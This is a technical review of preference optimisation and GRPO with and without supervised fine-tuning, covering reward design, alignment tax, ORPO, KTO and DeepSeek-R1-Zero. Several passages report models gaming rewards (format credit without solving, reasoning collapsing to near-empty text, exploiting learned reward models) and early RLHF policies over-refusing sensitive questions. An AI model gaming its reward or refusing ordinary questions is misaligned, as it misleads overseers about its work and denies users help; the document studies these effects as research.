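A response earns 0.1 if it contains the pair of tags that surround the output of executed code, and 0.2 if the program can extract code from the final answer. If the code runs and gives the correct optimal value, the response earns another 1.0. A model can therefore score 0.3 without solving the problem.

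Most of the paper's experiments started from instruction-tuned models. When training started from Qwen3-8B-Base instead, the model had trouble with the required format from early on, and its reward began to fall after about 60 steps. Qwen3-8B-Base had no instruction tuning, unlike the starting models in some other reports of failure.

The fall in reward doesn't prove that accuracy fell, because the reward combines format with correctness and Lu and colleagues give no benchmark scores for this run. The model may have solved fewer problems, broken the format more often, or both.

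Equal scores would explain a flat curve better than a falling one, so something else probably contributed, possibly the way GRPO scales rewards. Suppose none of eight responses solves the problem and only one contains the tags. That response earns 0.1 and the others earn 0, which gives it an advantage of 2.47. A correct solution would get the same advantage if it earned 1 and the others 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size between the two rewards.

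This can help a base model at first, because it learns the format long before it solves a problem. But it can also strongly reinforce whatever else was in the tagged response, including bad reasoning. The main runs also had no KL penalty. If the base-model run used the same setting, nothing in the objective would have pulled the policy back once its responses deteriorated. The published reward curve can't confirm either explanation, but separate curves for the three parts of the reward could.

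Instruction-tuned models did not have this problem. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved after three kinds of training, as an average over eight benchmarks and for two of them separately:

| Training | Average | MAMO ComplexLP | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64.6 | 55.9 | 14.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 69.6 | 76.6 | 23.5 |
| GRPO without further SFT | 70.4 | 64.0 | 30.1 |

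Skipping the extra SFT did not lower the average score, although results on individual benchmarks were quite different with and without it. Qwen3-8B, the version already trained to follow instructions, averaged 67.7% after the same kind of reinforcement learning. It is the same size as the base model that failed, so eight billion parameters were evidently enough for the task.

Lu and colleagues conclude that base models need SFT to learn the format before GRPO. The contrast supports this, but they compared training with and without SFT on the instruction-tuned 4B model rather than a base model. A more direct test would be to give Qwen3-8B-Base the same SFT and then repeat the GRPO run.

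### Failures that did not start from a base model

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar collapse in a model learning to use tools. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. The researchers wanted the model to try the ordinary tools first, even when one returned a temporary error. Completing the task with ordinary tools earned a reward of 1, resorting to a powerful tool too early earned −1, and most other outcomes earned 0.1. These rewards could shift slightly with length and efficiency.

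Without SFT, the reward fell rapidly towards zero during GRPO and stayed there. After SFT on 1,994 example conversations, the reward rose steadily during GRPO and ended close to its maximum. Yang and colleagues suggest that, without SFT, the pretrained model had learned too little about calling tools over several turns to generate successful responses.

But the collapse is weak evidence about base models, because the model had already been trained to reason. It was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, where "Thinking" marks a reasoning version, and before the collapse it scored 95.8% on GSM8K and 80.3% on MMLU. The result suggests that a capable model can fail in the same way when it lacks one particular skill.

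The length limit may also have contributed. Responses could have at most 2,048 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily use up before it calls a tool. Under the reward rules, a response that never calls a tool would earn roughly zero, which matches where the reward curve ends. The SFT examples had to fit several turns into 4,096 tokens, so they probably taught the model to reason more briefly. Reward fell in this run, but Yang and colleagues don't report benchmark scores after it.

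Kmainasi and colleagues also describe GRPO without SFT as a failure on one of their tasks, although the model improved. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, another model with reasoning training, to classify memes and explain its decisions. One dataset labels English memes as hateful or not hateful. The other, ArMeme, labels Arabic images as propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, or other.

Their main measure is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. An F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Because every class counts equally, a model that ignores a rare class scores badly even if most of its answers are right.

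| Training | Hateful memes: macro-F1 | ArMeme: macro-F1 | ArMeme: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 0.652 | 0.168 | 22.1% |
| None, prompted to reason first | 0.694 | 0.281 | 63.1% |
| GRPO without SFT | 0.75 | 0.332 | 70.9% |
| SFT, three versions | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.43 to 0.54 | 64.2% to 70.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.557 to 0.597 | 72.4% to 72.9% |

Without SFT, GRPO still beat the untrained model on both datasets, although on ArMeme the gain was smaller than with SFT. Yet accuracy on ArMeme was slightly higher than with SFT alone. This suggests that the model relied heavily on the most common label, "not propaganda", which is correct for 66% of the test images.

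Sampling could explain this pattern. GRPO can reward a correct rare label only if the policy writes it at least once in a group, and two of the four labels each apply to about 5% of the images. SFT shows the model every label, including the ones it would rarely choose.

### When a reward model replaces the checker

A checker usually gives eight useless responses the same score, so they have no effect on the policy, but a reward model almost never scores them exactly equally. If it scores seven bad responses at −3.0 and the eighth at −2.9, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single correct answer among seven failures. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the policy gets an update of normal strength even when the scores barely differ.

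This helps if the eighth response really is a little better, because the reward model can gradually move a base model from nonsense towards an answer, which a right-or-wrong checker can't do. But if the score reflects a systematic error, such as a bias towards longer text, it pushes the policy the wrong way each time. A lack of good responses is more likely to stall training when a checker does the scoring, whereas an unreliable reward model can make the policy worse.

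Such errors are likely on a base model's output, because comparisons between fluent responses from instruction-tuned models provide little information about how to rank broken ones, such as an endless list of questions or a copy of the prompt. An empty response to a harmful request can even look safe, as in Pant's experiment.

The KL penalty protects less here than in standard RLHF. When the reference is a base model, the penalty keeps the policy close to text that may be rare in the reward model's training data. In that case, a stronger penalty would keep the policy where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

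Experiments show reward rising without a matching gain in performance, but in the clearest cases the reward comes from a program or a vote instead of a learned reward model. Kmainasi and colleagues found that the model's responses quickly became shorter as its reward rose, especially on ArMeme. Its reasoning became almost empty, because the format and the label still earned reward. Adding a reward for reasoning that met a minimum length reduced the problem. Classification scores improved even though the reasoning deteriorated.

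They also trained their best models further on memes without labels, rewarding an answer if more than half of the model's own responses gave it. On the hateful-meme data, the model then answered "not hateful" more often. The share of hateful memes it recognised fell from 72.9% to 64.4%, and macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.79. The drop in recognition is real, although it comes from a single training run. On ArMeme, the same method raised macro-F1 from 0.597 to 0.612. Both models had already been through SFT, so these results reflect the reward rather than a lack of instruction tuning.

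Verma's book on training against programs describes a case in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so even a program that checks answers can reward the wrong thing. When reward rises and evaluation scores fall, Verma advises looking first at each component of the reward and at the model's behaviour. When reward stays at zero, the first things to check are whether scores vary within groups, whether the program can extract the answers, and how it rewards format.

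None of these experiments measures how accurately a reward model ranks a base model's malformed responses. Researchers could measure this by asking people to pick the better response in pairs from a base model, and in pairs from the same model after a short SFT stage, then checking how often the reward model agrees with their choices. Low agreement before SFT and high agreement afterwards would show that the reward model is unreliable on malformed text. Training a policy from each starting point with that reward model, while tracking both reward and benchmark accuracy, would show whether the ranking errors lower accuracy.

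## Is the cause small size or missing instruction-following ability?

Many of the base models that gained little from preference optimisation were small, so a lack of capacity could also explain some of the results. Training a model in a new behaviour changes weights that its other abilities depend on. On this view, a small model has little spare capacity, so it is more likely to lose one behaviour as it gains another.

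Small size might matter because unrelated directions overlap more in a narrower model. In a model whose hidden vectors have $d$ dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where zero means no overlap. That is about 0.044 for 512 dimensions and 0.011 for 8,192, the widths of the smallest and largest models in Anthropic's early alignment research. A change in one direction would disturb an unrelated one about four times as much in the narrower model. This is only a rough illustration, because real abilities don't lie in random directions.

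If small size causes the accuracy loss, a small model should lose accuracy even after SFT. If missing instruction-following ability is the cause, SFT should prevent the loss at any size.

### Early experiments with seven model sizes

The first evidence for an effect of size came from prompting. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They put 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, totalling about 4,600 words, before each test question.

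On two Python tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the assistant prompt made the smaller models write correct code less often, while the 13B and 52B models improved. The researchers suggest that the prompt confused the smaller models. A prompt can't erase knowledge, so a small model's score can fall simply because it handles the assistant format badly.

On Lambada, by contrast, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly, by an amount that depended little on model size. Changing the test's format affected accuracy far more than the prompt did.

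Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then applied RLHF at the same seven sizes. They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for the 13B and 52B models. With worked examples, the two large models scored about the same before and after training. On HumanEval, small models again got worse and large ones improved. The researchers left out the 3B code model because its training was unstable.

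The small models did learn from RLHF, since people preferred their responses afterwards, even for models more than fifty times smaller than the largest. The capacity explanation predicts this combination of better conversation and lower benchmark accuracy. Bai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models forgot less during fine-tuning, and they expect this partly explains their results.

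But several other things changed with size in this experiment:

- Almost all the preference data came from 52B models, so the reward models had seen little text like that of a small policy. The researchers found small models harder to train stably, and they name this mismatch as a likely reason.
- The multiple-choice prompts listed the options explicitly. This format tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones.
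- The models had no SFT on human-written answers. Instead, the researchers used context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the assistant prompt as it would with it.

The lack of SFT makes the result particularly hard to interpret. Context distillation can teach a model only what the prompt already brings out, and the assistant prompt helped large models more than small ones. The large models therefore probably began RLHF with more instruction-following ability as well as more parameters. Bai and colleagues did not vary the two separately, so either could explain their results.

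Their work is also relevant to the collapse of base Mistral after DPO on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, a dataset that came from this project. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers chose the more harmful response at each turn, and the conversation continued from there. The data therefore contain few good examples of how to handle a harmful request beyond refusing it. Many early RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question, such as advice to seek therapy. Even a 52B policy over-optimised harmlessness, so problems with this dataset also occur in models much larger than Mistral-7B.

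### Small models that already follow instructions

A newer study, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), varies model size while keeping instruction tuning in place. Li trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters in about 240 runs. The "base model" in the published tables is the official Instruct version before Li's training, so the study has no base model in the usual sense.

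The SFT data were correct solutions to GSM8K's training problems, and the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at those problems. The table shows strict accuracy on the GSM8K test, as a percentage. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. SGRPO is a form of GRPO.

| Further training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
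| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not given | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

DPO raised the strict score at every size, including 0.5B. It scored five points below SFT at 1.5B but seven points above it at 7B. SimPO ranked last among these methods at the three smaller sizes but first at 7B. The ranking at one size is therefore a poor predictor of the ranking at another.

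The 1.5B model's results also directly test whether a small model must lose one ability to gain another. DPO raised its GSM8K score by 18 points, while its average on three general benchmarks went from 59.30% to 59.24%. The 7B model's average on the same benchmarks fell from 68.93% to 68.72%. Both changes are negligible, and the smaller model did not lose more. The training was fairly light, with a very low learning rate, so a longer run might lower these averages noticeably.

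### How the scorer changed the result at 3B

The scorer makes the 3B model look much worse at arithmetic than the 1.5B model. When Li extracted the answers with a more flexible program, the untrained 3B model scored 62.9% instead of 10.7%. The strict and flexible scores, again in per cent, also show quite different effects of training. The 3B figures come from the first set of runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

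| Further training | 3B: strict | 3B: flexible | 7B: strict | 7B: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | not given |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

DPO raised the 3B model's strict score by about six points and lowered its flexible score by 20. SFT did nearly the same. Li says the training partly fixed the format because the gap between the two scores narrowed, but most of that narrowing came from the fall in the flexible score. The model may have solved fewer problems, or it may have written more numbers that caused errors in the flexible scoring.

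Format also accounts for part of the change in ranking. With flexible scoring at 7B, DPO comes first and SimPO drops to fourth of the five methods, behind IPO and KTO and just ahead of SFT.

Li attributes the 68-point difference in accuracy between the 3B and 7B DPO models to model scale. But the models already differed by 65 points on the strict score before training, and much of that gap arose because the 3B model followed the answer format poorly. In the runs that used LoRA at both sizes, DPO added about five points at 3B and eight at 7B. The 0.5B model's prompt also had no worked examples, while the 1.5B and 7B models received eight, so the differences between their scores can't be attributed to size alone.

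### Seeds and the 20 variants of DPO

After the main runs, Li found that changing the random seed had no effect on most of them, because the training code never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data. Runs with different seeds therefore saw the same examples in the same order. After fixing this, Li repeated the 1.5B runs with three seeds. At 3B, Li ran DPO with two seeds, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%, and the other methods with one. Li did not check the 7B results this way, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at that size is based on effectively a single run of each.

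If the DPO loss were the main reason for poor results in small models, a better loss might fix them. Li compared plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5B parameters, using five seeds for each. None of the variants was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

This doesn't prove that the other variants are equivalent. Li required a p-value below 0.0026 to allow for the 19 comparisons, and with five runs each, even a sizeable difference can miss that threshold. ORPO, which includes an SFT term in its loss, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but its p-value was 0.013. Li also used each method's published default settings rather than tuning them. Some of the runs may not have been independent, because 12 of the variants ended with identical losses under all five seeds, although the accuracy table shows variation for every variant.

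The model in this comparison already followed instructions. A loss that includes SFT might matter more for a base model, because it could teach that model to follow them.

### The alignment tax after SFT

SFT does not reliably protect a model's benchmark scores during later preference training. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the InstructGPT project, because Ouyang and colleagues published scores at three model sizes for the base model and each stage of training, including PPO, the reinforcement learning stage. The benchmarks include SQuADv2 and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and a French-to-English translation test. All the prompts included worked examples.

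| Test and size | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, 1.3B | 58.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| SQuADv2, 6B | 62.3 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| SQuADv2, 175B | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, 1.3B | 25.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP, 6B | 30.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| DROP, 175B | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation, 1.3B | 31.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
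| Translation, 6B | 35.5 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| Translation, 175B | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

After PPO, the largest model had lost the most on all three tests. Its SQuADv2 score was 18 points below GPT-3's, compared with 11 points for the smallest model. If small size caused the losses, the smallest model should have lost the most. The SFT results fit that explanation better, since the 1.3B model lost more than the 175B model on every test.

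The difference between the table's SFT and PPO columns is not exactly the effect of PPO, because the PPO runs started from models with a shorter SFT stage than those in the SFT column. The reading tests also compare the words of a response with a short reference answer, so a wordier style can lower the score without any loss of understanding. On some other tests, the 175B PPO model scored higher than GPT-3. For example, it scored 71.1% on RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, while GPT-3 scored 61.4%.

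The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text:

$$J_{\mathrm{mix}} = J_{\mathrm{RLHF}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $J_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the usual objective, $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added term. Setting $\gamma$ to 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes. Adding pretraining text reversed all or nearly all of the drop on SQuADv2 and part of the drop in translation, without changing people's preferences much, but it doubled the training time.

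A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. On the 1.3B model, the researchers raised $\beta$ to 100 times its default, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model, but the reading scores did not recover and the reward fell sharply. The penalty measures change only on the policy's responses to the training prompts, which may be why it does so little to preserve performance on other kinds of text.

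### Averaging the weights before and after

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the tax in a small model that was already instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations, and then trained it on HH-RLHF. In each round, the model generated several responses to a prompt and was trained on the one that a reward model scored highest.

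As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The researchers compared each score with the model's score after SFT, so a lack of instruction tuning cannot explain the losses.

They then tried several ways to reduce the tax, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties for changing the weights. Each one reduced the tax but also gave up some reward. The best compromise came from model averaging, which mixes the weights after SFT, $\theta_0$, with the weights after preference training, $\theta$:

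$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

If a weight changes from 2.0 to 2.5 during training and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the averaged model uses 2.1. A developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without further training. Replaying pretraining text, a method similar to OpenAI's mix, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

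Lin and colleagues also let the mixing ratio differ between the early, middle and late layers. For Zephyr-7B, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. The published table omits Zephyr's scores before DPO, so we can't tell how much of the tax the method removed.

Recent work still uses averaging, now usually called merging. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges pretrained and instruction-tuned weights and reports that this restores calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, while keeping or improving accuracy. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a model that went through SFT in Wolof and then DPO on about 234,000 pairs, none of them in Wolof. The developers got the best results by merging the original, SFT and DPO models with equal weight. This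 merge undoes part of the Wolof training as well as part of the DPO, so it can't show how much harm DPO did.

An aligned model can lose performance for reasons other than an alignment tax. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) distinguishes the forgetting of pretrained abilities from conflicts between goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. These conflicts can arise when developers train an already aligned model further. For example, a model that refuses more questions after safety training may still be able to answer them.

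These remedies would probably help a raw base model less, because neither teaches it to follow instructions. Averaging its weights with earlier ones, or training it on more documents, could preserve its knowledge but would also make it more likely to go back to continuing documents.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A good test would take base models of several sizes from one family and make two copies of each, one with SFT and one without. Every copy would then receive the same preference training on the same pairs. The result to compare is the change in accuracy during preference training, since SFT can itself raise or lower the starting score:

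$$\Delta(s,f) = A_{\mathrm{after}}(s,f) - A_{\mathrm{before}}(s,f)$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $s$ is the size of the model and $f$ records whether it had SFT. With invented changes in percentage points, the possible explanations would look like this:

| Explanation | Small, no SFT | Small, SFT | Large, no SFT | Large, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only size matters | −6 | −6 | +2 | +2 |
| Only SFT matters | −6 | +2 | −6 | +2 |
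| Either one is enough to prevent the loss | −6 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The third row would mean that large base models can learn from the pairs without SFT, perhaps because they already follow instructions better than small ones. Measuring how well every copy follows instructions before preference training would test this.

The experiment would also need several seeds, the same prompts at every size, and both strict and flexible scoring. Each size should have its own tuned learning rate, because a rate that suits a large model may barely change a small one. A third copy of each model could train on ordinary text for as long as the second trained on instructions. If only the instruction data helped, extra training alone would not explain the benefit.

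Studies that compare several starting models often vary both size and prior training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), for example, uses an 8B model that has had SFT and RLHF, a 7B model with SFT, and the 2.7B model Phi-2 after one epoch of SFT. A difference in results between the 8B model and Phi-2 could come from size or training.

*Balancing the Budget* comes closest to a full test of both causes, because it trained three sizes of Llama with and without SFT. Only the largest gained much from DPO alone, which suggests that both size and SFT matter. However, these runs are better evidence for why some models improve more than others than for why accuracy declines.

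DPO on the harmless part of HH-RLHF severely lowered the accuracy of the base Mistral 7B model but barely affected the instruct version, which is the same size, so size alone can't explain that loss. Reinforcement learning on optimisation problems succeeded with a 4B instruction-tuned Qwen3 model, but the reward of an 8B base model fell.

Neither model size nor SFT alone determines whether a model loses accuracy. Li's 1.5B model gained on GSM8K and kept its general accuracy, while the 175B InstructGPT model had losses. OpenLLaMA-3B lost accuracy despite having SFT, and Anthropic's 13B and 52B models gained without it, although context distillation had given them some training as assistants. For a small base model, adding SFT is still the more practical first step because it doesn't require paying for a larger model.

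## When does preference optimisation work without supervised fine-tuning first?

Preference optimisation has worked without a separate SFT stage on models of very different sizes. There are three likely explanations: the task may not require the model to follow instructions, the loss may itself train the model to imitate good responses, or the base model may already be able to answer questions.

### When a pair carries the same information as a label

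In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. An added layer turned the hidden vector at the last token into scores for "yes" and "no", so the model didn't write its answer as text. In each of the 283,011 preference pairs, the correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one.

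| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Feng and Yang ran each version once and reported its best checkpoint, so differences this small don't establish a ranking. They also tuned DPO's learning rate and beta in runs that started from the best SFT model, which may have slightly disadvantaged DPO without SFT.

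The near tie follows from the mathematics. Let $z$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one. With only two labels, the probability of the correct one is $\sigma(z)$. The version of DPO in this study has no reference model, so the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

Both fall only when $z$ rises. Beta, which was 0.2, changes how quickly the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, but not which label the model learns to prefer. Likelihood displacement can't occur, because any probability that the wrong label loses goes to the correct one.

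This equivalence does not hold with more than two options. On a question with four answers, a pair that compares the correct answer with one wrong answer gives no direct information about the other two. Written responses have far more alternatives. Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, but they did not try DPO without SFT on that task. After SFT, DPO raised the overlap with Shakespeare's own text by at most 0.28 points out of 100, about the standard deviation between random seeds.

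The paraphrase result therefore shows that DPO can teach a classification task from scratch, but not that it can teach instruction-following, because the added layer allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers.

### When the loss includes imitation

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed a loss for training a base model directly on preference pairs. They had fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF and found that the rejected responses became more likely as well. SFT was teaching the model to hold a conversation, but not which kind of response to avoid. Their loss adds a term for that:

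$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P_w \;-\; \lambda \log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}\right)$$

$P_w$ and $P_l$ are the length-normalised probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. The second compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds of a probability $P$ are $P/(1-P)$, and it falls as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The loss does not use a reference model.

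Suppose $P_w$ is 0.3, $P_l$ is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the value that Hong and colleagues used for Mistral-7B. The SFT term pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response with a strength of 1. The odds term adds 0.09 to this push and pushes down the log-probability of the rejected response with a strength of 0.10. The upward push is therefore about 11 times as strong as the downward one, whereas in DPO the two are equal.

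ORPO does supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training together, so it needs no separate SFT stage. Its SFT term teaches habits that the preferred and rejected responses share, such as stopping at the end, which largely cancel out in the DPO margin.

Hong and colleagues trained three base models on UltraFeedback. Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) won 71.8% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval after ORPO, against 48.4% after SFT and 50.6% after SFT and DPO. On IFEval, the better of two Mistral-7B versions trained with ORPO satisfied every instruction in 52.9% of prompts under strict scoring. The paper gives no IFEval score for the base model, but the result suggests that ORPO can produce a model that follows instructions.

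The comparison with DPO was uneven because ORPO ran for up to ten epochs on Phi-2, while SFT ran for one and DPO for up to three. An SFT run of the same length, equivalent to ORPO with $\lambda$ set to zero, would show how much of the gain came from imitation alone. The advantage was also less clear with smaller models. A reward model scored ORPO's responses above those from SFT and DPO in only 41.7% of HH-RLHF comparisons at 125 million parameters, but 70.9% at 1.3 billion.

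Including imitation doesn't remove every risk. When Hong and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 1.0 on Mistral-7B, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. On MT-Bench, this model did worse than the one with $\lambda = 0.1$ on mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better on role-play and the humanities. The tasks it did worse on have definite answers, as do the tasks in accuracy benchmarks.

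### Learning from single good-or-bad labels

KTO has no separate SFT term, but it treats good and bad responses independently. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. Each example is one prompt, one response and a label of good or bad. Let $r$ be the change in the response's log-probability relative to the reference model. The loss for one example is

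$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{good}} = \lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bad}} = \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big]$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are normally 1. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has moved overall. To calculate it, the program matches prompts with responses to other prompts, averages the change in log-probability and replaces a negative average with zero. With $z_0 = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a good response whose log-probability has risen by 12 nats has a loss of $1-\sigma(1)$, or 0.27.

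KTO differs clearly from DPO once training has made a bad response much less likely. Suppose beta is 0.1, the bad response's log-probability has fallen by 40 nats, the good one's hasn't changed and $z_0$ is zero. DPO's margin is then 4, and its push on the good response has dropped to about 4% of its original strength. KTO's push on the good response is still at full strength, because that response has its own loss. KTO may therefore keep training the model to produce good responses after DPO has almost stopped. At the start of training, however, KTO pushes the good response up as strongly as it pushes the bad one down, as DPO does.

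The part of the KTO loss for good responses can work much like SFT. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on good responses alone, KTO averaged 29.6 to 31.1 across six benchmarks, and SFT on the same data averaged 29.7. GSM8K was an exception, where KTO with a beta of 0.1 scored 12.5% and SFT scored 1.0%.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" bases its claim about skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on tests of the original Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters and Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the ones that SFT would have used as targets. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, Llama did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. None of the other methods tested could skip SFT without doing worse. Models trained with DPO alone gave much longer responses and tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.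 With the Pythia models, KTO and DPO did not differ significantly.

A later experiment in the same paper suggests that parameter count isn't the only condition. Llama 3 8B is smaller than either of the Llama models that could skip SFT, but its pretraining was newer. With KTO alone it scored 65.3% on BBH and 57.9% on GSM8K, compared with 65.2% and 60.2% when SFT came first. The paper has no scores for the base model, so these figures show only that skipping SFT made little difference to the scores.

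Later tests give the claim mixed support. Saeidi and colleagues found that KTO and CPO on base Mistral-7B both roughly matched SFT in conversation. *Balancing the Budget* found that a small share of SFT still improved KTO on Llama 3.1 8B, especially in mathematics. Both studies used models below 13 billion parameters, so neither repeated the original test at the sizes where it succeeded.

KTO's results also depend on the shape of its loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve $\sigma$ with a straight line, so the gradient on a bad response no longer shrank as the response became less likely. When they trained an SFT version of Mistral-7B, BBH accuracy was 6.1% with the straight line and 52.6% with normal KTO, while MMLU accuracy differed by only 1.3 points. Base Mistral's BBH score also fell much more than its MMLU score after DPO on the harmless part of HH-RLHF. The causes may differ,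 but in both cases preference training did more harm to accuracy on BBH, which requires a written answer, than on MMLU.

### When the base model can already answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known success without SFT. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The prompt described a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with tags around each part. A program rewarded correct answers and correct formatting with equal weight. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

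The starting score matters because GRPO needs some correct responses to learn from. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question. If a model solves every question 15.6% of the time and its attempts are independent, about 93% of these groups of 16 contain at least one correct response. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true share was probably different, but the base model could clearly solve some questions before training.

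The reference model also constrained the policy only weakly. DeepSeek used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the base model was the reference for only the first 4% of them.

R1-Zero's rewards came from a program that checked answers, so it is not an example of preference optimisation. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning after finding that the policy could exploit them during large-scale training. R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weaker at writing and general questions.

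DeepSeek brought SFT back for DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for wider use. It first fine-tuned the model on thousands of example conversations, then used reinforcement learning, a larger SFT stage and a second round of reinforcement learning. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, concludes that these rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages. That conclusion is an interpretation of the order of training, since DeepSeek's paper describes no run that used preference rewards from the start.

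### How templates bring out the ability to answer

In their study of R1-Zero-like training, Liu and colleagues measured how readily six base models answer questions. They gave each model 500 mathematics problems and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response was an attempt to answer the problem, correct or not, or merely a continuation of the text.

The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often without one, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. It answered more often with a template like the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, so pretraining had already given it some ability to answer.

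The researchers also measured pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight responses is correct. They considered all six models ready for reinforcement learning based on these scores.

A badly chosen template can make later training look more effective than it is. Without a template, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek's template lowered this to 7.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 40%. That is a gain of about 32 points over the score with DeepSeek's template, but about seven over the score without a template.

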